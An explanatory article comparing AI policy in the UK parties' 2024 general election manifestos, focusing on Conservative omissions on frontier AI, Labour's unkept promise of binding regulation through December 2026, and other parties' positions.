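# AI policy in the 2024 UK general election manifestos

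## What had Sunak's government done about AI, and did its manifesto promise more?

Most party manifestos for the UK general election of 4 July 2024 mentioned artificial intelligence (AI). The Conservatives had been in office since 2010, and their leader, the prime minister Rishi Sunak, had hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He had also set up the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), a government body that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In February 2024 his ministers had argued that the law would eventually need to impose duties on the few companies building such models. The Conservative manifesto, published on 11 June, promised neither these duties nor any other new measure on frontier AI.

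### The weight of a manifesto promise

Courts will not enforce a manifesto. A government that drops a promise faces criticism in Parliament and the press, and perhaps loses votes at the next election. It can also pass laws it never promised, so a policy missing from a manifesto may still become law.

A manifesto promise does carry constitutional weight in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. Under the Salisbury convention, peers do not vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto commitment, or wreck it by amendment, though they may still revise it. The convention dates from 1945, when a Labour government with a large Commons majority faced a House of Lords dominated by Conservatives. Viscount Cranborne, who led the Conservative peers and later became Marquess of Salisbury, accepted that they should not block what voters had endorsed. Even where the convention does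 not apply, peers can delay most bills by only about a year. But AI changes month by month, so a delay that long would matter, and a manifesto commitment would help a minister avoid it.

### Regulation by sector, testing by consent

Conservative policy rested on a white paper, a formal statement of government plans, published in March 2023. Ministers left AI to existing regulators, each working in its own field under existing law, rather than writing a general AI law or creating an AI regulator. This is known as the sectoral approach. To keep the regulators roughly consistent, ministers gave them five principles, which they had no legal duty to follow: AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable; their workings should be suitably open and explainable; they should treat people fairly; someone should be accountable for what they do; and people should be able to challenge a harmful decision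 and have it put right. CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024), a law firm's guide to the manifestos, contrasts this approach with the European Union's AI Act, a single law written for AI.

Ministers reasoned that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on what people use it for. They still held that view of the large majority of systems a year later, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), their response to a public consultation on the white paper.

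For frontier AI, Sunak's government relied on agreement with the companies. Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain should not "rush to regulate". City AM's *Rishi Sunak* records his argument that the government would be better placed to choose the right action once it understood the risks. In the same week, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, insisted that ministers had to draw up AI safety regulation faster than they had passed their online safety law, or the technology would have "moved on" (PoliticsHome, *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*). The two positions did not quite conflict, since a government can start late and then move fast, but Camrose was already discussing when and how to regulate and seemed to assume that regulation would come.

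The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration and promised to work together on the risks of the most powerful AI systems. Before the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked seven frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did.

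The new Institute grew out of an earlier taskforce. Its staff were to test advanced models, do basic research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. Leading companies had pledged "priority access" to their systems, and governments and companies had agreed that models should be tested both before and after release, but these commitments were voluntary, so the Institute's access depended on developers' consent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the Institute was not a regulator. The Institute would also not certify any model as safe, because officials doubted that the available techniques could justify doing so. If its testers found a dangerous capability, they would raise it with the developer and work with the rest of government.

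### The case for binding rules, February to May 2024

The manifesto is best compared with the government's consultation response of 6 February 2024, much of which defended the sectoral approach. Ministers allocated £10 million to build up regulators' expertise and asked 14 regulators, including the communications regulator Ofcom and the Bank of England, to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. But the department conceded that the approach left a gap in the regulation of frontier AI.

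Officials illustrated the gap with a hypothetical case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a powerful model that a foreign developer had trained on biased employment records. The firm rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. Equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it is last in the supply chain and least able to fix the model. The foreign developer could fix it but may be beyond the law's reach. The same flaw might appear in a hospital or a bank, under different regulators, none of which is clearly responsible for the underlying model.

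The department's answer was "targeted binding requirements", legal duties that a company can be penalised for breaking, for the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Officials suggested they might identify these companies with a threshold that combined the compute (computing power) used to train a model with its scores on tests of capability in risky areas, and that would be updated as the technology changed. The duties might include disclosures about training data, risk management, rules on corporate governance, and steps to prevent misuse or unfair bias.

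Ministers put the proposal among the headline points of the UK government's press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. They also acknowledged the weakness of relying on goodwill. The department noted that companies were competing hard to release ever more capable systems, and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

The department set no date for legislation. It wrote that every country would ultimately need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured", and that the UK would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". First, ministers would have to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer enough, that not all the relevant companies would keep to voluntary measures, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also need confidence that new duties would cut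 the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. These are demanding tests, and ministers alone would decide when the evidence met them. The department listed ten sets of questions still to settle, including when it might be necessary to pause the development of a model. Its only deadline was to publish an update on the work by the end of 2024.

Two months later, the Financial Times was the first to report that the government was drafting AI legislation. ITPro's *UK AI regulation* summarised the story, in which people briefed on the plans said that a law might require developers of the most sophisticated models to share their algorithms with the government and provide evidence of safety testing. The rules would apply to the underlying models, not to the applications built on them. A Bloomberg report, carried in The Star's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for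 most powerful models* (2024), said that officials were at an early stage, no bill was imminent, and the government would probably not consult until France had hosted an AI conference in late 2024 or early 2025. Both accounts of the drafting rely on unnamed sources. Sunak's spokesman, Dave Pares, said on the record that the UK was in no rush, but that all countries "would eventually need to introduce some form of AI legislation", which was almost exactly the government's position in February.

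Meanwhile, the UK and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May, which again produced only voluntary commitments. *What do the Pope, the Republic of Korea and the Labour manifesto* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists them. Sixteen AI companies from countries including China and the United States signed Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Leading developers that had not yet published a framework for measuring the risks of their models agreed to do so before the French summit, and 27 countries agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks.

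Sunak called the election on the summit's second day, which left Parliament two days to finish its business. Among the bills that ran out of time was the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would have created a central AI authority. The bill came from Lord Holmes, a backbench peer, rather than the government, and had already passed the House of Lords.

### What the manifesto contained

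The manifesto mentions AI by name only a handful of times in more than 70 pages. The main passage, on innovation, begins by likening AI to the steam engine and electricity, and claims that the UK is "already leading global work on AI safety". That clause is the manifesto's only reference to the Conservatives' record on AI. The manifesto does not name the AI Safety Institute, the Bletchley summit or the Seoul commitments, although it mentions the 2023 Farm to Fork Summit on food and an investment summit in Northern Ireland. It also omits the regulation of AI in general, including the five principles, the sectoral approach and the binding requirements that ministers had argued for in February.

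The Conservatives did promise the following:

- To continue investing "over £1.5 billion in large-scale compute clusters", both to exploit the potential of AI and to support research into its safe and responsible use. This is the only promise in the manifesto with any link to AI safety.
- To double digital and AI expertise in the civil service. The same list includes a promise to shrink the service to its size before the pandemic.
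- To use AI in the National Health Service (NHS) to free doctors' and nurses' time for patients, and to create a new route by which cost-effective medical technology, including AI, would spread quickly through the service. The first of these sat within a £3.4 billion plan for NHS technology.
- To ensure that creators are "properly protected and remunerated for their work", while making the most of AI in the creative industries.
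- To create an offence of making sexualised deepfake images, that is, realistic fakes made or altered with AI. Labour promised a ban too, and Parliament legislated after the election.

A few other passages, like the one on deepfakes, concern AI without naming it. The party backed facial recognition for the police and technology to help clinicians read MRI and CT scans faster. It also expected automated vehicles on British roads within the next Parliament, "thanks to our new world-leading legislation". That reference to an existing law is the closest the manifesto comes to AI regulation.

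The manifesto promised creators less than it appears to. Rights holders and AI developers had spent months in a government working group on the use of copyright works to train models without agreeing a code of practice. Ministers said in February that proposals would follow soon. Bloomberg's sources said that by April officials had suggested changing copyright law to let creators opt out of having their work scraped. The manifesto includes neither that proposal nor an alternative, as lawyers at CMS pointed out.

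Published summaries of the Conservative manifesto are unreliable. The law firm CMS left out the deepfake offence and listed a deepfake ban only under Labour. Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) reported that the "promotion and oversight" of AI featured heavily, which overstates the attention given to AI in a manifesto with one clause on AI safety and another on research.

The trade press was right, however, that the manifesto offered little new. Computer Weekly found "little by way of new commitments" and described a continuation of existing programmes. The Law Gazette likewise saw no major new policies or laws. Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open-source technology, was harsher. She complained in ITPro's *Conservative Party outlines tech sector plans in new manifesto* (2024) that more than a year of hard work on AI had been "largely omitted", and called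 the manifesto an "opportunity missed". Her criticism was only partly about safety, since she wanted a broad digital strategy that included skills, infrastructure and open source, but she was right that the manifesto left out most of the work on AI.

### The compute money after the election

The promise on compute had lapsed by the end of the summer. It restated a 2023 commitment, which *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (Coveney and Highfield, 2024) traces to an announcement of £900 million in March of that year. The money was for an "exascale" supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource, which funds computing power for AI research.

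In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of these plans. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports that £800 million of this was for the exascale machine at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource. The department said the previous government had announced the money but never allocated it in its spending plans, The Herald reported. Peter Kyle, Labour's science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that November that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). A separate £300 million for the AI Research Resource was funded and went ahead.

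Kyle had an obvious interest in blaming his predecessors. The university had believed in the project enough to put up a £31 million building for the computer, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024). Both accounts can be true, because a government can announce a machine, and a university can prepare for it, before the Treasury has set the money aside. The shelved £1.3 billion and the surviving £300 million total £1.6 billion, which fits the manifesto's "over £1.5 billion". If these are the same funds, as seems likely, about four-fifths of the Conservatives' only promise relevant to AI safety had no budget when they made it. The government revived the Edinburgh project in 2025.

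### Why the manifesto left frontier AI out

Sunak, his ministers and his advisers do not seem to have explained the omission in public, so any account of their motives has to be inferred from what they published before and during the campaign.

The simplest explanation for the manifesto's omission of an AI bill and the Institute is that the Conservatives planned to continue their existing policy. Under the February timetable, the government owed an update by the end of the year. According to Bloomberg, a consultation would follow around the time of the French summit, and a bill could come only after that. The government had no decision to announce in June, and Sunak's slogan was to stick to the plan. This explains the absence of a bill well, but it explains the absence of the Institute less well, since the manifesto promised to continue many other things, including compute. The Conservatives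 also named bills on tobacco and vapes, drivers, and the railways for their first King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. A promise to keep the Institute going would have committed them to little that was new.

Alternatively, Sunak's team may have turned against its February position. The manifesto's passage on regulatory reform gives this some support, because the party declared its belief in "reducing the burden of regulation", and new duties on technology companies would have been hard to reconcile with that. But the passage is about small businesses and laws inherited from the European Union, and nothing in it withdraws the case for binding requirements. The law firm CMS could not tell from the manifesto whether the party meant to continue with the sectoral approach or to legislate. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, another law firm's review, found no sign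 that either main party planned a comprehensive AI law, but the February proposal had not been for one. Confirming a change of position would take a statement from someone involved or an earlier draft that included the promise. Without either, the idea rests only on the promise's omission from the manifesto.

In *AI will change everything*, the journalist Sean Thomas complained in the Spectator that the whole election was ignoring AI. *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, observed instead that AI now appeared in nearly every manifesto, having been almost absent in 2019. The Conservative manifesto partly supports both views. It discussed AI where it meant growth or more time with a doctor, but said almost nothing about testing frontier models, which offers voters no visible benefit. The search for votes would explain the absence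 of the Institute and the summit better than continuity does. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Labour faced the same voters and still promised binding regulation. On the evidence available, the Conservatives most likely left out a frontier AI law because they had not yet decided to have one, and left out the Institute because they did not expect it to win them votes.

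## What did Labour promise, and has it kept the promise?

Labour won the election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the companies that build frontier AI, which the Conservatives had left out of theirs. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do this, and on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against one. Labour did keep the other promise in the same sentence of its manifesto, a ban on making sexually explicit deepfakes, although the offence did not come into force until February 2026.

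### Half a sentence on page 35

The Labour Party's *Change* (2024), published on 13 June, promises to make the development and use of AI safe through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This frontier AI promise shares a sentence with the deepfake ban, in a passage on innovation in the chapter on economic growth.

As worded, the promise was for duties that would be legally binding and would cover the development of models as well as their use. This went further than the Conservatives' sectoral approach. (Labour's manifesto also uses the phrase "sectoral approach", but to mean industrial support for particular sectors.) The wording leaves almost everything else about the promise open.

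Labour did not explain how it would pick the companies. "Most powerful" could mean models trained with more than a set amount of compute, models that score above some level on dangerous tasks, or the market leaders' current models. Each definition would cover a different set of companies. Labour also did not describe the duties it would impose. A duty to publish a safety policy and a duty to obtain a licence before training would both count as binding regulation, but the second would constrain a developer far more.

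Labour also didn't say who would enforce the promise. Just before making it, the manifesto proposes a Regulatory Innovation Office, but that office was to help existing regulators update their rules and speed up approvals, not to police AI companies. The AI Safety Institute was the obvious candidate, but the manifesto never mentions it.

Labour also set no deadline for regulating AI, although it promised employment legislation within 100 days and a defence review within a year. Its costings contain no line for AI regulation, and according to a note, unlisted policies would have no cost or would draw on existing budgets. Labour had therefore set aside no new money for a new regulator, if it planned one.

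### Kyle's more detailed proposals

Peter Kyle, then the shadow technology secretary, had been more specific. On 4 February 2024 he told the BBC programme Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg that Labour would replace the voluntary code on testing with a statutory one. Companies would have to give the government their test results and explain what they were testing for. The Guardian reported the same day that developers would also have to notify the government before building systems above a certain level of capability, and carry out safety tests under independent oversight. Before the election Labour also proposed requiring developers to protect their models with strong information security.

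These proposals gave the promise a rough threshold and a list of duties, but still no enforcer or penalties. The manifesto left out all of this detail, which made it harder to judge whether Labour had kept the promise. The omission may have suited a future minister, however, because the Salisbury convention would protect almost any bill on frontier developers under a promise this broad.

Some lawyers found Labour's position similar to that of the Conservatives, who published their own case for binding requirements two days after Kyle's interview. The two were close in substance, as both singled out the few companies developing frontier AI. The Conservatives' list of possible duties was, if anything, longer. But the Conservatives argued for legislating later, if certain conditions were met, whereas Labour promised to legislate. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI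 regulatory model survive its election* mocked those conditions as a policy of mañana.

### From the King's Speech to December 2026

Labour weakened its commitment within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers published a list of about 40 bills with the speech, and none was an AI bill.

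In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, was still telling a Financial Times conference that legislation would come in the next year. He said it would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the Institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. The campaign group ControlAI also records Kyle saying that Labour would work to make the commitments mandatory, and points out that they are still voluntary.

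In January 2025 Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Most of its 50 recommendations were about compute, data, skills and the use of AI in public services, and ministers immediately accepted nearly all 50. The government had still not opened a public consultation on the frontier bill.

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the Institute would become the AI Security Institute and concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse. The Institute went on testing frontier models, but the change did not give it the legal independence that Kyle had talked about in November.

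Ten days later the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they had delayed it again, until the next session of Parliament, because they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but no bill appeared. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, one witness said they had heard that even the consultation had slipped into the following year, and described the government's public position on AI as "uncritical and deregulatory".

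A new parliamentary session opened in 2026, and there was still no bill on frontier AI. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker demanded an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker called for an immediate AI bill covering every sector, which is much more than Labour had promised.

By the autumn Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and ministers were again describing a law as a possibility. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that they "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration".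 More than two years after promising to legislate, Labour held roughly the same position as the Conservatives had in February 2024.

Ministers may also have been divided. In his letter, Narayan denies having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

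The closest the government has come to a frontier law is an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it tabled on 19 October 2026. A week earlier, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had announced a "suite of measures" on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

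Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, as giving wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that is right, ministers are acquiring part of what Kyle proposed without calling it an AI law. But the clause is part of a cyber security bill, and its effect will depend heavily on secondary legislation. Byrne's committee, which reported a month later, was not persuaded that the clause had solved the problem of access to models.

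That report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), sets out in detail what UK law still lacks. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs. They found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. Several correspond to Kyle's old proposals:

- The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
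- Nobody independent has to verify a company's claims about safety.
- Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before they release a model.
- Controls on training, on internal use before release and on containment are insufficient.

There is also no power to halt deployment, no compulsory incident reporting and no adequate protection for whistleblowers, but Kyle had not proposed any of these in opposition.

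### Why ministers have held back

Reynolds gave the government's clearest explanation on 6 December 2026, on the same BBC programme where Kyle had promised a statutory code. He feared that the UK might lose access to frontier models if it legislated (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said that much of the AI race was between the United States and China, and that no country could pass such a law alone. He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, because he thought it would be counter-productive. Labour had proposed a similar duty in February 2024. Days before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

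Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes Reynolds as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. That is true, but it does little to answer the case for a law, because Byrne's committee did not expect a law to remove the risks either. The committee wrote that no single approach would be enough, and recommended international cooperation alongside new duties at home.

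The argument about access is more serious. The committee itself acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. The Guardian reported that officials also fear the Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. That access is valuable. The Institute recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. A law that drove developers away could leave the UK knowing less about frontier AI than it does now.

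Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union is a partial test of this. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the leading American companies still sell there. Meta did withhold some models from the EU in 2024, citing the unpredictability of European regulation, so Reynolds's fear has some basis. The UK is also a smaller market than the EU, so a company might find it easier to leave. On this evidence, a UK law seems more likely to delay or restrict some products than to cause a general withdrawal.

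Most frontier developers were already foreign in June 2024, when Labour promised to regulate them, so Reynolds's argument applied then too. The Trump administration's hostility to foreign regulation of American technology companies is newer, and probably explains more of the change than the companies' location does.

His concern about access also shows how little the present arrangement guarantees. If companies would withdraw over a legal duty to accept testing, they could also withdraw for some other reason. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not ensure early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety.

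Ministers' further objection to legislation is the pace of change. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a speaker for the government argued that "static forms of regulation" might not suit AI, and pointed to the Institute, the Regulatory Innovation Office and a project called the AI Growth Lab. The committee agreed that regulation must become more flexible, but still wanted legislation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggests that legislation could be flexible if ministers took interim powers while the science of AI safety matures and left a possible frontier regulator to a later bill. It also recommends that the government publish a clear timeline for that bill, which the government has not done.

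Labour has time to keep its promise, because the next election is not due until 2029. But Reynolds objected to a national law in itself. More time would not remove that objection, though an international agreement might. Byrne's committee is gathering evidence on whether the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. Parliament would probably still have to pass a law before a convention could bind companies in the UK.

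### The deepfake ban and the smaller promises

Before the election, it was already an offence in England and Wales to share a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person shown. Labour promised to ban making sexual deepfakes too. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, pressed the new government with her own bill, and Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

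The Act became law in June 2025, but ministers brought the offence into force only in February 2026, after an outcry over people using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs. The law is narrower than the manifesto's promise, which made no exception for consent, but Labour almost certainly did not mean to ban images that their subjects had agreed to.

The government has made reasonable progress on the innovation promises. It launched the Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2024. Labour had also said that its industrial strategy would remove planning barriers to data centres, and in December 2024 ministers changed national planning policy so that councils must take account of the need for data centres. The Action Plan added "AI growth zones", areas with faster planning approval and better access to power. Progress has been slower on the National Data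 Library, which was to bring together existing research programmes and support public services. Ministers funded it in 2025 but were still working out its design at the end of that year.

In its manifesto, Labour promised to use AI to make diagnosis faster and more accurate, and to double the number of CT and MRI scanners in the NHS. It justified the new scanners partly by claiming that machines with "embedded AI" are better at finding small tumours. The October 2024 Budget included £1.5 billion for surgical hubs and scanners. Labour had costed the doubling at £250 million a year by 2028–29, so it is too early to call that promise broken.

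The manifesto contains nothing on AI at work or on AI and copyright, but it promises to implement Labour's *Plan to Make Work Pay* "in full". In that plan, Labour said it would examine what AI means for jobs and skills, and require employers who wanted to introduce surveillance technology to consult and negotiate with unions or staff representatives. The government introduced its Employment Rights Bill in October 2024, just inside the promised 100 days, and Parliament passed it in December 2025. The Act does not contain the duty to negotiate over surveillance technology.

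## What did the Liberal Democrats, the Greens, Reform UK and the other parties say?

The Liberal Democrats and the Greens both wanted rules for AI in general, not just for the handful of frontier developers that Labour promised to regulate. Neither party mentioned frontier models or the AI Safety Institute in its passage on AI. Reform UK's programme contains nothing on AI. Among the parties that stand only in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and Alliance made the firmest calls for regulation.

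### The Liberal Democrats' framework

The Liberal Democrats launched their manifesto on 10 June and later won 72 seats, becoming the third-largest party in the Commons. In their chapter on business and jobs, the Liberal Democrats (2024) promised a "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sectoral regulatory framework for artificial intelligence". The framework would promote innovation while giving AI users, developers and investors certainty. It would also establish "transparency and accountability for AI systems in the public sector", and require AI and the handling of personal data to be accurate, open, unbiased and respectful of privacy.

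The Conservatives' five voluntary principles also applied in every sector, so the word "cross-sectoral" does not in itself mean a break with their approach. The Liberal Democrats did not say whether their framework would have legal force. Lawyers at CMS could not tell whether the party meant to build on the 2023 white paper or start again. "Well-resourced" suggests more money for regulators, but the passage names no regulator and no penalties.

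In *Manifesto Review*, a survey of what the parties said about AI and work, Gent (2024) complained that the Liberal Democrats did not explain how they would make public-sector AI accountable. That criticism is fair, but Gent also thought they had ignored AI in the private sector, which goes too far. The framework was meant for developers and investors too, and the line on bias and privacy is not limited to public bodies.

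The party's international plans were more specific. The party would negotiate British participation in the Trade and Technology Council, a forum that the European Union and the United States set up in 2021, so that the UK could "play a leading role in global AI regulation". It would also work with other countries on "common standards for AI risk and impact assessment, testing, monitoring and audit". Joining the council required the consent of both its members, and the council could coordinate policy but not make law. Ministers had last met there in April 2024, and it appears to have been dormant since Donald Trump returned to office. Gent objected to the idea, expecting the council to put transatlantic economic and strategic aims ahead of citizens' concerns.

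Other promises on AI appear elsewhere in the manifesto. Ropes & Gray's *Election Manifesto Overview* (2024) lists the AI framework on page 19 and the promises on facial recognition on page 94. The Liberal Democrats would halt live facial recognition by both the police and private companies, according to Caabu's *Liberal Democrat Manifesto 2024* (2024), an advocacy group's extracts from the text. CMS notes that the party's stated reason was that the technology is most likely to misidentify black people and women. The Conservatives, by contrast, wanted the police to use it. The Liberal Democrats also promised a "legally binding regulatory framework for all forms of biometric surveillance" and support for treaties on the limits of technology in modern warfare, according to Computer Weekly.

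The party also proposed using citizens' assemblies to guide the state's use of AI and algorithms. In these assemblies, ordinary people study a question and make recommendations. Gent called this by far the party's most innovative idea. The law firm Withers' *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* quotes the Liberal Democrats calling AI "one of the most significant challenges we face".

The Liberal Democrats' AI passage does not mention the AI Safety Institute or distinguish frontier AI from other AI. CMS and Computer Weekly both reviewed the party's technology promises and report no mention of either elsewhere in the manifesto. The promise of common testing standards is the closest to a policy on the Institute, since testing models was already the Institute's job. A Liberal Democrat minister would probably have used the Institute for this work, but the party did not say so.

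Since the election, the Liberal Democrats have pursued the public-sector part of their policy in the House of Lords. In September 2024 Lord Clement-Jones, their technology spokesman there, introduced a bill to make public authorities assess the algorithms they use in decisions and publish details of them. It did not become law. In 2025 Liberal Democrat peers also voted for amendments that would have made AI developers disclose the copyright works they train on. The government opposed the amendments and the Commons rejected them. They went beyond the party's manifesto, in which CMS had found nothing on AI and copyright. In a policy paper for its spring 2025 conference, the party proposed a National AI Strategy.

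### How general rules differ from frontier rules

Before the election, the law firm Pinsent Masons compared the Liberal Democrats' framework with Conservative and Labour policy on frontier AI. The Conservative and Labour policies differed mainly in how legally binding they were, while the Liberal Democrats were trying to solve a different problem.

Suppose a council buys a simple program to score benefit claims for fraud risk, and it wrongly flags people who have recently moved house. Labour's duties would not apply, because the program is not frontier AI and its developer is not one of the "handful of companies" in Labour's manifesto. The Liberal Democrats' framework would apply, because a public body is using AI, the people affected may not know it, and the scores are inaccurate.

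Suppose a company finishes training a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and so far runs it only in its own offices. Rules about fair and transparent use barely apply to the model because no claimant, patient or customer has dealt with it yet, but frontier rules can apply from the start of training.

A frontier regulator would enforce rules on few companies, though it would need staff able to test the most advanced models. A general framework has to cover every hospital, bank and employer that uses AI, and suit both a spam filter and a cancer scanner. The EU's AI Act deals with this by sorting uses according to risk. It bans a few outright, and Osborne Clarke points out that these include systems that infer employees' emotions at work.

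The workplace also illustrates what a general framework could add in Britain. The UK has no single regulator for employment, and Osborne Clarke observed that this risked leaving a gap in the regulation of AI at work under the sectoral approach. Ministers had issued guidance on using AI in recruitment, but employers did not have to follow it. The Trades Union Congress published its own draft bill on AI and employment in April 2024. Frontier rules would help only where an employer's software was built on a frontier model, and even then they would not govern how the employer used it.

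The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI and also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. The Liberal Democrats could have included similar duties in their framework, and Labour could have added general rules to its rules for frontier models, but neither party promised both.

### The Greens and precaution

The Green Party of England and Wales, which won four seats, came closer to promising both, though only by implication. CMS found no mention of AI in the manifesto on the party's website, only in the longer downloadable version. The policy there is a few sentences under "Digital rights", in the chapter on art, sport and culture.

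The Green Party's *Manifesto for a Fairer, Greener Country* (2024) acknowledges that AI has "enormous potential for good, when well regulated". Elected Greens would push for a "precautionary regulatory approach to the harms and risk of AI". A precautionary approach generally means restricting a technology when serious harm is plausible, without waiting for proof. This was nearly the opposite of the Conservative position in February 2024, which was to legislate once understanding of the risks had matured. The Greens did not say how much evidence of danger they would require, or whether precaution might mean licensing models or pausing their development.

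They would also align the UK with "our neighbours in Europe, UNESCO and global efforts" to support "a coordinated response ...". Of the five manifestos CMS compared, only theirs discussed alignment with Europe.

The European part of this promise mattered far more than the rest. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has non-binding recommendations on the ethics of AI, which its members, including the UK, adopted in 2021. The EU, however, had given final approval to its AI Act three weeks before the Greens launched their manifesto on 12 June. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If the Greens meant to copy the Act, they were proposing more detailed frontier regulation than Labour was. But "align"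 could also mean looser cooperation, and the manifesto does not specify which they meant.

The Green manifesto's passage on AI is mostly about present harms. Elected Greens would aim to secure fair access to the technology's benefits while addressing "any bias, discrimination, equality, liberty or privacy issues". They would "insist on" protecting the intellectual property of artists, writers and musicians, and ensure that AI does not "erode the value of human creativity". The manifesto does not say whether developers would need a licence to train on creators' work. It also mentions "future risks of AI", which is broad enough to include the dangers of frontier models, but it never names frontier AI or the AI Safety Institute.

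The Greens promised to protect workers' rights and interests where AI causes "significant changes in working conditions". Their chapter on work contains a more concrete promise, though it does not mention AI. It would give people who work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo the right to see their data and to appeal against management decisions. Gent points out that algorithms often make those decisions.

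Two other Green policies would affect AI without naming it. Elected Greens would push to end police use of facial recognition software. This covers more than the live systems the Liberal Democrats objected to, but not private companies' use. The Greens would also amend the Online Safety Act to prevent "falsehoods, fakes and half-truths", presumably including deepfakes, from manipulating political debate.

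### Reform UK and the Workers Party

CMS found no express reference to AI in Reform UK's programme, which the firm described as a working draft called "our contract with the people". Reform UK's *Our Contract with You*, the version for the 4 July election, does not mention AI either.

The document was short, at about 6,700 words against some 25,300 in the Conservative manifesto, according to *Wmatrix corpus analysis of UK General Election Manifestos* (2024) by UCREL, a language research centre at Lancaster University. Length is not the whole explanation, because the Scottish National Party (SNP) manifesto mentioned AI and was only about 7,800 words long.

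Some of Reform UK's general promises would still have affected AI. The party promised a British Bill of Rights that would protect data and privacy, limit surveillance of the public and hold "those monitoring us" to account. It also planned to scrap thousands of laws that it thought held business back, as well as the EU laws that Britain had kept after Brexit. It therefore seems unlikely to have wanted a British version of the AI Act, but the text doesn't show what it thought about testing frontier models.

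George Galloway's Workers Party, which lost its only seat, had no detailed AI policy. According to Gent, the party thought it was too early for one because the implications of AI were potentially so large. It said it would watch the technology "with great attention" and wanted it under "sufficient community control".

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The SNP, which won nine seats, treated AI mainly as an opportunity. Gent quotes its aim "to capitalise on the technological revolution" by giving AI priority in research and investment. The party also wanted public services to benefit from AI in an "open, ethical and transparent" way. Scottish ministers run most public services in Scotland, so the SNP could pursue this without Westminster.

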